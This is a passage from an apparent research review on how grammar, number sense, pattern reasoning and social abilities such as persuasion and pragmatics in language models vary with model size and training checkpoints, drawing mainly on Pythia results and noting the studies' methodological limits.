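The finished models scored as follows:

| Pythia model | Grammar | Number sense | Typicality | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 72% | 0.83 | 0.21 | 19% |
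| 160M | 75% | 0.95 | 0.26 | 45% |
| 410M | 82% | 0.93 | 0.28 | 61% |
| 1B | 81% | 0.94 | 0.28 | 67% |
| 1.4B | 82% | 0.93 | 0.28 | 73% |
| 2.8B | 83% | 0.96 | 0.27 | 76% |
| 6.9B | 81% | 0.91 | 0.28 | 72% |
| 12B | 83% | 0.85 | 0.29 | 76% |

Pattern reasoning improves by 26 points between the two smallest models, then by less and less until it levels off. A study with only the smallest and largest models would have shown a 57-point difference, but not the sizes at which most of the improvement occurred. Number sense is slightly worse in the largest models than in mid-sized ones.

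During training, all four abilities developed mainly between 100 million and 20 billion tokens. Grammar improved most between 250 million and 7 billion tokens, and pattern reasoning between 1 billion and 20 billion. Both then improved more slowly, while number sense and typicality became unstable. Shah and colleagues compare this order with that of children, who develop language before abstract reasoning, but call the match weak.

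The windows are too wide to count as jumps, since the grammar window ends at 28 times its starting point. They also contain fewer checkpoints than the total suggests, because Pythia has few checkpoints early in training. Only six per model fall within the grammar window. All eight models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the timing could partly reflect that order, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. The repeated runs in PolyPythias could now be used to check this for the smaller sizes.

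*CogLM* (2024) tests language models with 1,220 questions based on Jean Piaget's theory of child development. It rates GPT-4 as comparable to a 20-year-old and reports that model size matters. But it tests finished models, and their scores can't show whether they passed through anything like childhood stages during training.

### How the abilities compare

| Ability | Evidence | Shape |
|---|---|---|
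| Persuasion by one message | 24 models | Steady gain per tenfold increase in size, possibly flat at the top |
| Persuasion in conversation | Open models with identical post-training | Steady gain per tenfold increase in computation |
| Explaining a speaker's intention | Ten base models | Generally rises with size |
| Explaining non-literal remarks | Four GPT-3 sizes | Rises at every step |
| Recognising indirect requests | Four GPT-3 sizes | No reliable trend |
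| Grouping emotions | GPT-2 and three Llama sizes | Rises with size |
| Moral content of internal states | 37 checkpoints of one model | Rises early, then levels off |
| Pattern reasoning | Eight Pythia sizes, 154 checkpoints each | Rises steeply, then levels off |

No social ability in the table has a well-established jump with model size. The clearest declines as models grow are on the true-belief half of the false-belief test, where a growing bias lowers accuracy. The drop on the test of "some" came with instruction training rather than size, and the scoring of that test is doubtful.

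Trends are weakest on tests where a model has to use what a particular person knows. These include indirect requests, the test with exact numbers, and the false-belief passages, on which Pythia stayed at chance. Pythia improved steadily in grammar and pattern reasoning, so the suite is capable enough to show development in general. But the tests also differ in format and in how much guessing helps, so a fair comparison would test every ability on the same models in the same format.

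None of these studies measured a social ability with a continuous score across many model sizes and many training checkpoints. For persuasion, the obstacle is the number of readers needed. At 360 readers per checkpoint, following one Pythia model through all 154 checkpoints would take about 55,000 people. Tests of emotion naming, indirect requests and moral dilemmas need human participants only for a baseline, and researchers could run them on the existing checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2.
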